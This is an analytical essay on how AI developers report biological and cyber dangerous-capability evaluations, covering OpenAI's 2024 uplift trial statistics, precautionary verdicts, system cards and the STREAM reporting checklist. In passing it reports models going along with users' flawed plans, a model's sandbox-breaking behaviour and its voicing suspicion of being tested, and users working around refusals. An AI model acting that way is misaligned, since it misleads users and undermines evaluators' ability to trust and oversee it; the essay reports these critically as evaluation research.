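In the same month, OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) described a trial with 100 people. Half were biologists with PhDs and laboratory experience, and half were students who had taken at least one university biology course. In each group, 25 randomly chosen people had GPT-4 and the internet, and the other 25 had only the internet. The biologists with GPT-4 used a research version that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students with GPT-4 used the standard version and lost time trying to get round its refusals.

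Each person worked alone through five written tasks, one for each stage from choosing an agent to releasing it. Graders scored the answers from 1 to 10 without knowing which ones had AI help. With GPT-4, biologists scored an average of 0.88 points higher on accuracy and 0.82 higher on completeness, while students scored 0.25 and 0.41 higher. OpenAI reported that none of the differences was statistically significant and that GPT-4 provides "at most a mild uplift".

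"At most" is the wrong phrase for this result because it implies an upper limit, and 0.88 is the biologists' average gain. The upper limit is the top of the confidence interval, which would have been about 1.9 points if the gain had been only just significant on a one-sided test. OpenAI listed as a weakness that the trial could detect only very large effects, so it could not have ruled out a larger gain.

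Some summaries of OpenAI's study made stronger claims than OpenAI did. A LessWrong summary was titled *OpenAI report also finds no effect of current LLMs on viability* of bioterrorism attacks, although its text noted that the study couldn't detect small effects. The newsletter item *GPT-4 Biothreat Risk is Low* called the additional risk negligible. In its discussion section, OpenAI instead interpreted the results as a sign that GPT-4 without refusals may help experts find information about biological threats.

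### Did the statistics hide an effect?

The main dispute about the trial concerned a Bonferroni correction, which reduces false positives by dividing the significance threshold by the number of tests. Without it, 50 tests of a useless treatment at the 5% level will produce two or three significant results by chance, on average. OpenAI compared five measures on five tasks for each of two groups of people, which makes 50 comparisons. If it corrected for all of them, a difference would have needed a p-value below 0.001 to count as significant.

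A stricter significance threshold makes real effects harder to find. With 25 people on each side, an uncorrected one-sided test has an 80% chance of detecting a gain of about 0.7 standard deviations. At the 0.001 level, the gain would have to be about 1.1 standard deviations to have the same chance of detection. OpenAI disclosed in a footnote that a single test of total accuracy, with no correction, would have been significant.

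Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, argued that this single test was the right one. The trial had one obvious question, whether GPT-4 makes people more accurate, and he said researchers don't need to correct for multiple comparisons when they test one question chosen in advance. He also noted that on all five tasks, more biologists with GPT-4 than without it reached 8 out of 10. If GPT-4 made no difference, he reasoned, that would be as likely as five coins all landing tails, or 1 in 32. On the formulation task, 4 of 25 biologists with GPT-4 reached that mark, compared with 1 of 25 without it.

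Marcus is right about the main test, but his other figures are weaker. The same 50 people did all five tasks, so a group that happened to contain better biologists could win all five. The coin comparison therefore exaggerates the evidence. He also picked the task with the 4 to 1 split after seeing the results, and a split at least that wide in GPT-4's favour would happen by chance about 17% of the time.

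OpenAI's discussion also supports him. Like Vaccaro and colleagues, OpenAI warned that missing a real danger could do far more harm than a false alarm. It could therefore have led with the uncorrected result and put the corrected one in the footnote. When a finding of "no significant difference" depends on the choice of analysis, developers should report both analyses side by side. They can avoid most of the argument by registering their main test in advance.

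Walsh pointed out a problem that neither analysis would fix. Participants who missed an early step got no credit for correct later steps in that part of the task, so someone who made one error could score much like someone who knew almost nothing. An attacker could correct a single error, and the average score wouldn't show how many participants were that close to succeeding.

### From "not significant" to "cannot rule out"

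The 2024 studies put the burden of proof on showing danger, so unclear results read as reassuring. Company safety frameworks began to reverse this. Under the policy Anthropic applied in 2025, a model needed stronger safeguards if it had reached a threshold or if the company had not yet determined that it was far enough below one, so an inconclusive result led to more protection.

Anthropic had concluded that Claude Sonnet 3.7 did not need the ASL-3 safeguards. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic wrote that it had not yet determined whether the model needed them, but applied them anyway. It had ruled out the need for anything stricter than ASL-3, and said it might remove the safeguards if further tests showed that the model was below the threshold.

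The distinction confused some readers, including one in an Effective Altruism Forum discussion, *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, who was unsure how reaching ASL-3 differed from being treated as if the model had reached it. It made no difference to people using Opus 4, because the same filters were running either way. It did matter to anyone who wanted to know how dangerous the model would be if stolen, because Anthropic had given a firm answer about the safeguards but not about the capability.

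In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI treated the agent as High capability in biology and chemistry as a precaution, although it lacked definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm.

OpenAI used the same wording in a different sense on 7 August 2026, when its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that its upcoming Astra model had Critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI had reached that view the night before, based on test results and expert assessments. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI then expanded its safety testing. By 18 August, the company had "preliminary evidence" that Astra may meet the threshold, according to its *Pacing model development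 in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the company now believed Astra met the threshold.

The wording for Astra went from "cannot rule out" to "may meet" to "meets" in 25 days. Astra's "cannot rule out" came early in an investigation that already had strong evidence, while Opus 4's reflected tests that couldn't settle the question. Readers can't tell these situations apart from the phrase alone, so a report should explain whether the results point towards the capability or are merely too weak to exclude it.

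In biology, the provisional verdict has since become the normal one. In its June 2026 card, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5's strong general performance, together with the results of red-teaming and a planning exercise, would lead it to classify the model as CB-1 by default unless it had compelling evidence to the contrary. (CB-1 is the threshold for known weapons.)

### Significant uplift, but below the threshold

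Two claims in the same card look contradictory. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 does not cross CB-2, its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, but also wrote that the model without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

A model can provide serious uplift without crossing CB-2 because the threshold is about replacing an expert. A model crosses it if it would let a well-funded team design and deploy a new weapon, from start to finish, when the team would otherwise have to recruit one of a few world-leading specialists. Suppose such a team has a 2% chance of success alone, 6% with the model and 20% with the specialist. The model triples the team's chances, which is serious uplift, but it is no substitute for the specialist.

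Anthropic explains this apparent contradiction in the body of the card but not in the executive summary. It thinks Mythos 5 can probably speed up expert teams and materially raise their chances of success, but is too weak at open-ended ideas and at recovering from critical errors to replace most world-class expertise. The executive summary describes CB-2 only as concerning novel weapons, so someone who reads no further can't resolve the contradiction. The wording is also confusing, because a model crosses CB-1 if it can "significantly help" people with basic training, but significant help isn't enough for CB-2.

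The evidence for and against CB-2 ability was close. Anthropic's strongest sign of this ability came from an exercise in which six biologists with PhDs, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to design a way to protect crops from an engineered plant disease. Three of the biologists were plant disease specialists. Two of the three non-specialist teams beat all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

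Mythos 5 rarely produced ideas that reviewers found new, and it tended to accept a user's flawed plan even when it had noticed the flaw. In a separate trial, five three-person teams planned catastrophic biological scenarios, and every plan had critical gaps. Anthropic could not test the model's biological designs in a laboratory, so nobody knew whether they would work.

Anthropic's account is more useful than a bare "threshold not crossed" because Anthropic reported an unwelcome finding alongside the reassuring verdict and called that verdict much less clear than for earlier models. It also acted on the finding by restricting Mythos 5 to vetted partners and adding biology filters to Fable 5, the public version. Anthropic wrote more bluntly in its launch announcement that models of this class "pose a substantial risk of uplift to malicious actors" because of their abilities in cybersecurity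 and biological research.

The explanation still has two gaps. Anthropic thinks the model may now be able to replace world-class experts "in a few areas", but doesn't say how many areas would put it over the threshold. It also never defines "significantly". In the chemistry trial, Anthropic reported "significant uplift" for seven chemists who had the model over three who had only the internet. A reader can't tell whether "significant" is a statistical claim, which a comparison group of three could support only if the gap were very large, or just means a big difference. "Large" or a number would be clearer.

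A critic could fairly say that the threshold is in the wrong place if a model can significantly help a state weapons programme and remain below it. This objection concerns Anthropic's policy rather than its reporting, and readers can raise it only because the company published both claims.

### Does precautionary wording inform anyone?

The first argument for precautionary wording is that wrongly clearing a dangerous model could do far more harm than wrongly treating a harmless one as dangerous. In the latter case, filters will block some researchers' legitimate questions, which Anthropic admitted happens with Fable 5. Precaution also lets a company build safeguards before it is certain it needs them, which was one of Anthropic's reasons for taking this approach with Opus 4. It also reduces the temptation to interpret an awkward score as reassuring, because the release no longer depends on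 that interpretation.

But a precautionary verdict can spare a developer from saying what it found. Anthropic acknowledges in the Mythos 5 card that it "may go into less detail" on whether a model has crossed a threshold when the model may be over it and the company already has the necessary safeguards, because its overall risk assessment then depends less on the answer. This makes sense for a company with limited time, but it is less helpful to a government that wants to know how close publicly released models might be to the same ability, or what an attacker who got past the safeguards would gain.

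A "cannot rule out" verdict also becomes less informative as it becomes routine. If a developer gives it to 99% of models that have the capability and 95% of those that don't, a reader who thought there was a 20% chance of the capability should raise that estimate only to about 21%. "Cannot rule out Critical" was news in August 2026 partly because no earlier OpenAI model had received it. GPT-5.6 Sol and a few earlier models already had the lower High rating, according to SiliconANGLE, so readers would have learned little from another High.

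Developers can keep the precaution and avoid both problems by reporting the finding separately from the action. For example, a report could state that the company is applying its strictest biology safeguards, and separately that the model beat every expert on two knowledge tests, that an uplift trial was inconclusive, and that four of seven evaluators thought the model was probably over the threshold. Readers could then distinguish between models that have the same safeguards but different findings. Developers should also state what result would lead them to remove the safeguards, which Anthropic did only in general terms for Opus 4.

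### What a negative verdict needs

Proposals for better reporting and the disputes over the two 2024 studies suggest that a negative verdict should include five things. The table applies them to those studies.

| What readers need | RAND, 2024 | OpenAI, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Who did what | Teams of three researchers wrote attack plans for four scenarios | Biologists and students, working alone, answered five written tasks |
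| How hard testers pushed the model | Two unnamed models with safeguards on, and a two-page guide for users | Refusals off for biologists only; no browsing or other tools |
| The largest effect the result doesn't exclude | About 0.8 points out of 9, calculated from the published scores | Only very large effects were detectable |
| What nobody tested | Laboratory work; how close the models were to being useful | Laboratory work, groups, and new kinds of threat |
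| How long the finding holds | Models of summer 2023 | GPT-4 of 2023, with a warning about future systems |

Both studies disclosed most of this, so their critics could make specific objections. But the sentences that other people repeated did not include it.

STREAM already covers much of the list for benchmarks. But McCaslin and colleagues don't directly ask for the largest effect that a result can't rule out, although a reader can often work it out from a confidence interval. Vaccaro and colleagues fill that gap with their advice to plan a trial around the smallest effect that matters for safety.

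Marcus's objection that nobody can prove a null hypothesis holds for an effect of exactly zero, but a developer can still rule out an effect large enough to worry it. It can decide before the trial how large a gain that would be, and claim to have ruled out uplift of that size only if the whole confidence interval lies below it. Statisticians use the same logic to test whether two treatments are equivalent, and it is how Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial could exclude a fivefold uplift. For a task that the model never completes, the developer can compare the upper limit on the model's success rate with a threshold in the same way.

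News stories drop the last item on the list, the period for which a finding holds, before any other. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025), published by RAND, argued that models could already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons. It drew on examples rather than a controlled trial and concerned newer models, so it doesn't refute the 2024 result. But anyone who still remembered that result as "language models do not increase the risk" was relying on tests of models from 2023. A report should date a negative verdict and name the events after which it no longer holds, such as new tools, further training or the release of the model's weights.

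### A vague verdict, rewritten

Suppose the developer of the invented model M ran an uplift trial and put this sentence in its model report:

> Extensive evaluations found no evidence that M meaningfully increases biological risk.

A version with all five items might read:

> M's developer could not rule out that M gives novices substantial help with growing cells, a step in producing viruses, and has applied its stronger safeguards as a precaution. In May, 120 adults without laboratory training tried to grow harmless cells over ten sessions. Of the 60 who had M, 27 succeeded (45%), compared with 24 of the 60 who had only the internet (40%). The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −13 to 23 percentage points. Before the trial, the developer told a government institute that it would be worried by a gain of 15 points, which the trial was too small to exclude. Participants had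 four hours of training, and those with M used a version with web search and without refusal training. The developer did not test teams, people with laboratory experience, a version with extra training on biology data, or any other stage of making a weapon. It expects better tools to make M more useful within six months, and will repeat the trial by November, or sooner if M gains new tools.

The rewritten version adds detail and also changes the verdict. The original sentence was defensible because the difference was not significant, but most readers would have taken it to mean that M is safe. The trial is inconclusive because the interval extends above the 15-point mark. With the same success rates, the developer would have needed about 190 people in each group, instead of 60, to bring the top of the interval below 15 points.

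Journalists will shorten the longer version to fit a headline. The developer can shorten it first and keep the most important number: "The trial was inconclusive. M might raise novices' success rate by as much as 23 points, so the company has applied its stronger safeguards."

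## What published model reports contain when held against the checklist

In October 2025, two months after STREAM came out, three of its authors (Reed et al.) used it to score model reports from OpenAI (on o3, released in April 2025), Anthropic (on Claude Opus 4, May) and Google DeepMind (on Gemini 2.5 Pro, June). All three reports came out before STREAM, so the scores show what developers disclosed without being asked.

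### Three reports from spring 2025

The sample favours companies that disclose a lot. Reed and colleagues considered only developers that had voluntarily committed to testing for chemical and biological risks, and only public reports with enough detail to score. Some other companies had published no report on their main models. The study also covers only benchmarks, so it leaves out Anthropic's uplift trial on planning a bioweapon attack.

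Two of the authors scored most tests before all three met, but only one made the first assessment of the Gemini report, because time was short. They sent their scores to each company's safety team, invited objections and considered them before settling the final version. They also published the reasons behind their scores, which matters because people who score reports against their own standard have a stake in the result.

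The table shows how many of the criteria that apply to a test it met at least partly.

| Report | Test | Criteria met at least partly |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | ProtocolQA, in an open-ended version | 11 of 20 that apply |
| o3 | Long-form questions on biological risk | 8 of 22 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Laboratory biology questions from FutureHouse (its best result) | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Virology and weapons-knowledge questions (its best results) | 5 of 19 |
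| All three | The best result on each criterion from any test | 16 of 23 |

Of the 16 criteria in the last row, 8 were fully met by at least one test and the other 8 only partly. No report met the remaining 7 criteria even partly. Under STREAM's scoring rules, a developer that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would therefore earn 8 full points and 8 half points, or 12 out of 23. That would be a good deal higher than any of the three companies scored, but still only about half marks.

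### Two tests that readers could misjudge

OpenAI's o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on the single-answer form of the Virology Capabilities Test. On the harder form, which SecureBio recommends, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Anyone relying on OpenAI's report would have missed this improvement.

OpenAI is only partly to blame. It stated which format it had used, and it couldn't have noted the difference from SecureBio's recommendation, which was published after the o3 report. But it could have warned that a tie between two models of different ability might mean the test could no longer distinguish them. OpenAI was clearer about ProtocolQA, explaining that it had turned a multiple-choice test into an open-ended one.

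The lack of sample questions is a plainer omission. Anthropic wrote that its private 33-question test of Claude Opus 4 covered knowledge of biological weapons and "specific steps of the weaponization pathway", but printed no sample question. The other two companies printed none for any of their tests either. The danger of revealing sensitive information is a weak reason to leave them out, because OpenAI had already published sample questions with the sensitive parts removed when it reported its GPT-4 trial in January 2024.

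None of the three reports described the developer's elicitation in full, and none stated what evidence would have led to a higher risk rating. Anthropic published a threshold for each benchmark but did not explain how it would combine the results into a verdict. OpenAI used "indicative thresholds" internally. Reed and colleagues accept that developers may have good reasons to prefer overall judgement to a fixed rule. They ask only for an indicative set of results that would signal a substantially higher risk than expected, which the developer could revise later.

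### Longer system cards in 2026

Reed and colleagues had the impression that model reports were becoming more detailed, and the reports have become long. In *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*, Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) gathered 22 model and system cards totaling about 476,000 words. The system cards averaged about 30,700 words, and Anthropic's were the longest.

More companies now publish model reports. According to Campsie and colleagues, xAI's Grok 4.6, released in August 2026, was the first Grok model with extensive documentation. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, an online index from the same project, covers 28 models from nine developers, including Meta, Mistral, Moonshot AI and DeepSeek.

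The extra length hasn't made models easy to compare. Developers often test different things, and even when they use the same benchmark, they may choose different questions, tools or reasoning settings. Campsie and colleagues point to Mowshowitz's commentaries, some book-length, as a sign of how hard the cards are to read.

Three biological tests from autumn 2026 give some idea of which gaps have closed. They come from only two companies, so they can't represent the whole industry. Ranking these companies alongside Google and Meta would require reviewing Google's and Meta's newest model cards in the same way.

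For its test of GPT-Rosalind-6's biorisk knowledge, OpenAI disclosed the number of attempts, an indicative mark of 80%, and two scores, one of which counted refusals as correct. One score is above the mark and the other is below it, so readers can see that the result depends on how refusals are counted. In 2025, Reed and colleagues had urged OpenAI to publish marks like this one.

For its RNA design task, Anthropic disclosed the time limits for Claude Mythos 5.1 and the human participants, and that the model had a graphics processor and one million tokens. This is much more detail than most reports gave in 2025. But outside reviewers estimated that the participants had two to ten times the model's resources, and they asked Anthropic to show how the score changes with a larger budget. They could not have compared the budgets without the disclosure.

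In Anthropic's 16-hour biology exercise for Claude Mythos 5.2, teams worked with the model on research problems, one of them about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria). Graders estimated that people would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the teams' reports without the model, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. No report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. According to passages Mowshowitz quotes from the card, Anthropic also disclosed that the teams had trouble with its products and tools, that the model overestimated how new its ideas were, and that it cited literature of only shallow relevance.

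Anthropic was open about the limits of the exercise, but its results are hard to interpret. In 27 of 32 answers, participants said the task would have been impossible in 16 hours without the model. Only a team working without the model could test those opinions. The working-day estimates also depend heavily on the task. Graders gave 40 to 95 days for the crop-protection plans that teams made with the earlier Mythos 5, so a reader comparing the two exercises might think the newer model was weaker. Mowshowitz's complaint that the card did not say what score would cause concern also applied to its cyber results.

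### What one extra number can do

A brief disclosure, such as a sample size, can make a result much more useful. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the model rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published software vulnerabilities, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off. Because Anthropic gave the number of vulnerabilities, readers can calculate the sampling margins, which are about ±1.4 and ±1.8 points, so the gap is clearly not due to chance. They can also calculate that Mythos 5.2 missed about 190 vulnerabilities and Opus 5.5 about 342, a bigger change than the article's "10.2% relative increase" suggests.

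Critics can also challenge a company's verdict more easily when its report includes intervals. Mowshowitz reports that the Mythos 5.2 card estimated that Anthropic's progress had accelerated 1.88 times, with a 95% interval from 1.62 to 2.28, and that 32 of 100 recalculations reached the company's threshold of two. He argued from those figures that Anthropic couldn't confidently deny having crossed it. He adds that the day after the release, Anthropic updated its S-1, a document that US companies file before selling shares to the public, to state that it had met the threshold on the basis of progress it expected.

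Admitting uncertainty also takes little effort. In its *System card* for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic wrote that it held its verdict on novel weapons "with some uncertainty", which partly meets STREAM's criterion on uncertainty and disagreement. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic also disclosed that Mythos 5.2 was the recent Claude model that most often voiced suspicion of being tested, which makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

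Developers also sometimes explain why results are missing, so critics can dispute the reason without having to guess it. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) gives no results for abilities outside biology, and explains that the model was comparable there to GPT-5.5, from which OpenAI had trained it. Its biological evaluations include the open-ended ProtocolQA test from the o3 report, which OpenAI was still using in June 2026.

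The June 2026 *System card* for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 has a changelog. Two days after publication, Anthropic used it to credit the Center for AI Safety for its part in the virology test and to correct several errors. A dated changelog lets readers who quoted an earlier version check whether the figures they quoted have changed.

### Has anyone adopted STREAM?

No leading developer seems to have announced that it follows STREAM. A company can adopt individual items without mentioning the standard. OpenAI may have done so with its 80% mark, though there is no evidence that STREAM was the reason.

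SecureBio, an evaluator outside the companies, helped develop the AEF-1 standard with other members of the AI Evaluator Forum and has adopted it for all its assessments. AEF-1 is meant to keep assessments independent and transparent, so it governs the evaluator's conduct more than the contents of a model report. SecureBio also publishes some of its own reports before or around a model's release, such as its report on GPT-5.5. These reports can supply expert comparisons that the developer left out, but only for models that developers let SecureBio test.

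The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) also tracks disclosure, and it includes cyberattack tests, which STREAM doesn't cover. For one developer, it lists 23 private challenges made with the firm Irregular and simulated networks of 25 to 50 computers made with Carnegie Mellon University. It also notes the model's tools, the baselines and the system card pages that describe them. An index like this is more useful for finding information than for judging whether the information is enough, which STREAM assesses with half and full points.

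Measuring how much reporting has improved since spring 2025 would require scoring newer reports in the same way, as Reed and colleagues recommended. The results would be more convincing if the scorers had not helped write STREAM, and if they published how often their scores agreed before they discussed them.

### Gaps across all AI testing

Poor documentation is common well beyond tests of dangerous capabilities. *Evaluation Cards* describes a system that gathers published test results into one database and marks what is missing. By June 2026 the database held 101,955 results from 30 organisations, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks.

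Of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and scoring method, 96.5% lacked at least one of the few settings needed to repeat the test. The token limit was missing from 95.6% and the temperature from 93.9%. Every entry for an agent test lacked the evaluation plan and the limits. On 180 pairs of model and benchmark that both developers and outsiders had reported, the developers' entries contained none of the basic settings, while the outsiders' entries contained 16.6% of them on average.

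The team also checked each benchmark against a list of 28 items, such as its purpose and known limitations. The median benchmark had 3 of the 28 items (10.7%).

These figures probably understate how much developers disclose. The database takes its results from other databases, leaderboards and volunteers, so it can miss a setting that a company printed in the appendix of a system card. It also found detailed descriptions for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks, so the median benchmark lacks one, and its low score partly reflects what the software collected. The team replies that the gaps are in the public record and would appear on any platform using the same sources. That is a fair answer for readers who rely on those sources, but it doesn't show how much a developer disclosed in its own report.

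Third, only one party had published a score for 98.2% of model and benchmark pairs. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of 181 groups. Some of these differences are noise, since the threshold isn't adjusted for sample size. Two runs of the same model on the same 100 questions of evenly spread difficulty would differ by more than 5 points about a third of the time. Differences in prompts and tools presumably explain much of the rest, but readers can't separate them from noise when nobody records the settings.

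Most of these benchmarks have nothing to do with weapons, but the figures are relevant because the same reporting habits carry over to dangerous capability evaluations. Other parties can also rescore a model on a public benchmark, which they can't do with a private test like Opus 4's 33 questions.

### What the missing items would cost

*Evaluation Cards* argues that checklists take too much effort, repeat work that companies have already done for their system cards, and have seldom been widely adopted. Its software instead extracts what it can from published sources and shows the reader each gap in plain words. It accepts incomplete entries and gives no grades.

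This would remove part of STREAM's burden, because software can copy a question count or an expert average from a benchmark's paper. But it can't extract unpublished sample questions or thresholds that nobody has set. The table sorts the main gaps by the work needed to close them.

| Item | What the developer would have to do | Example of a company or institute that has done it |
|---|---|---|
| Question count and published expert scores | Copy them from the benchmark's paper | OpenAI and Anthropic, for expert scores on the virology test |
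| Confidence intervals | Calculate them from existing results | Google DeepMind, on the virology test |
| A sample question | Choose one and black out the hazardous parts | OpenAI, in its 2024 trial of GPT-4 |
| Elicitation details | Write up existing records, and show sensitive parts to an attester | None of the three in spring 2025 |
| What would have changed the verdict | Decide before the test | OpenAI in part, with a mark for one test |
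| Scores at larger budgets | Run the test again | The UK's AI Security Institute, on cyber tasks |
| A new human baseline | Recruit and pay experts | Anthropic, using Dyno Therapeutics' earlier participants |

The first four rows need almost no new research, and they include two of the three items that Reed and colleagues singled out as missing from every report. The complaint about burden is therefore weakest for the items on which reports did worst. It is stronger for the last two rows, though STREAM allows developers to skip a human baseline if they give a good reason.

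Length is a more serious problem than it seems. A report with ten tests could need up to 185 answers, and at 50 words each they would add about 9,250 words, or 30%, to an average system card. A table like STREAM's template would take less space than prose and would put each fact in the same place every time. Developers could also describe a test once in a permanent document and then report only what had changed. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026 with its third system card in ten weeks, which already presents the case on alignment risk as a list of changes from the previous one. Mowshowitz likes the format but fears that old arguments will stay in use for too long because each change looks small. A full restatement once or twice a year would reduce that risk.

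It is harder to tell which gaps are deliberate. Reed and colleagues offer two explanations for the items that no report contained: developers hadn't thought of them, or practical concerns deterred them, such as security, commercial value or the fear that questions would leak into training data. The first explanation no longer applies to these three companies, because their safety teams received the scores in 2025. If their newer reports still lack a sample question, the companies have either chosen to leave it out or given it low priority.

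The score that would have changed the verdict may not exist. Mowshowitz describes Anthropic's decisions at the margin as "a function of vibes", meaning that the company gathers a lot of data and then forms an impression. If he is right, Anthropic has no such score to report and would have to change how it decides to produce one. This is the only item for which a developer can fairly say that meeting STREAM would take more than a better write-up.

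Developers could settle much of the argument over the burden of reporting by measuring it. A safety team could fill in STREAM's template for its next release, log the minutes spent on each item, and publish the totals with a brief reason for each item left blank, such as "hazardous", "proprietary", "not measured" or "no time". Critics would then know which blanks to question a company about, and McCaslin and colleagues would learn which criteria to shorten.
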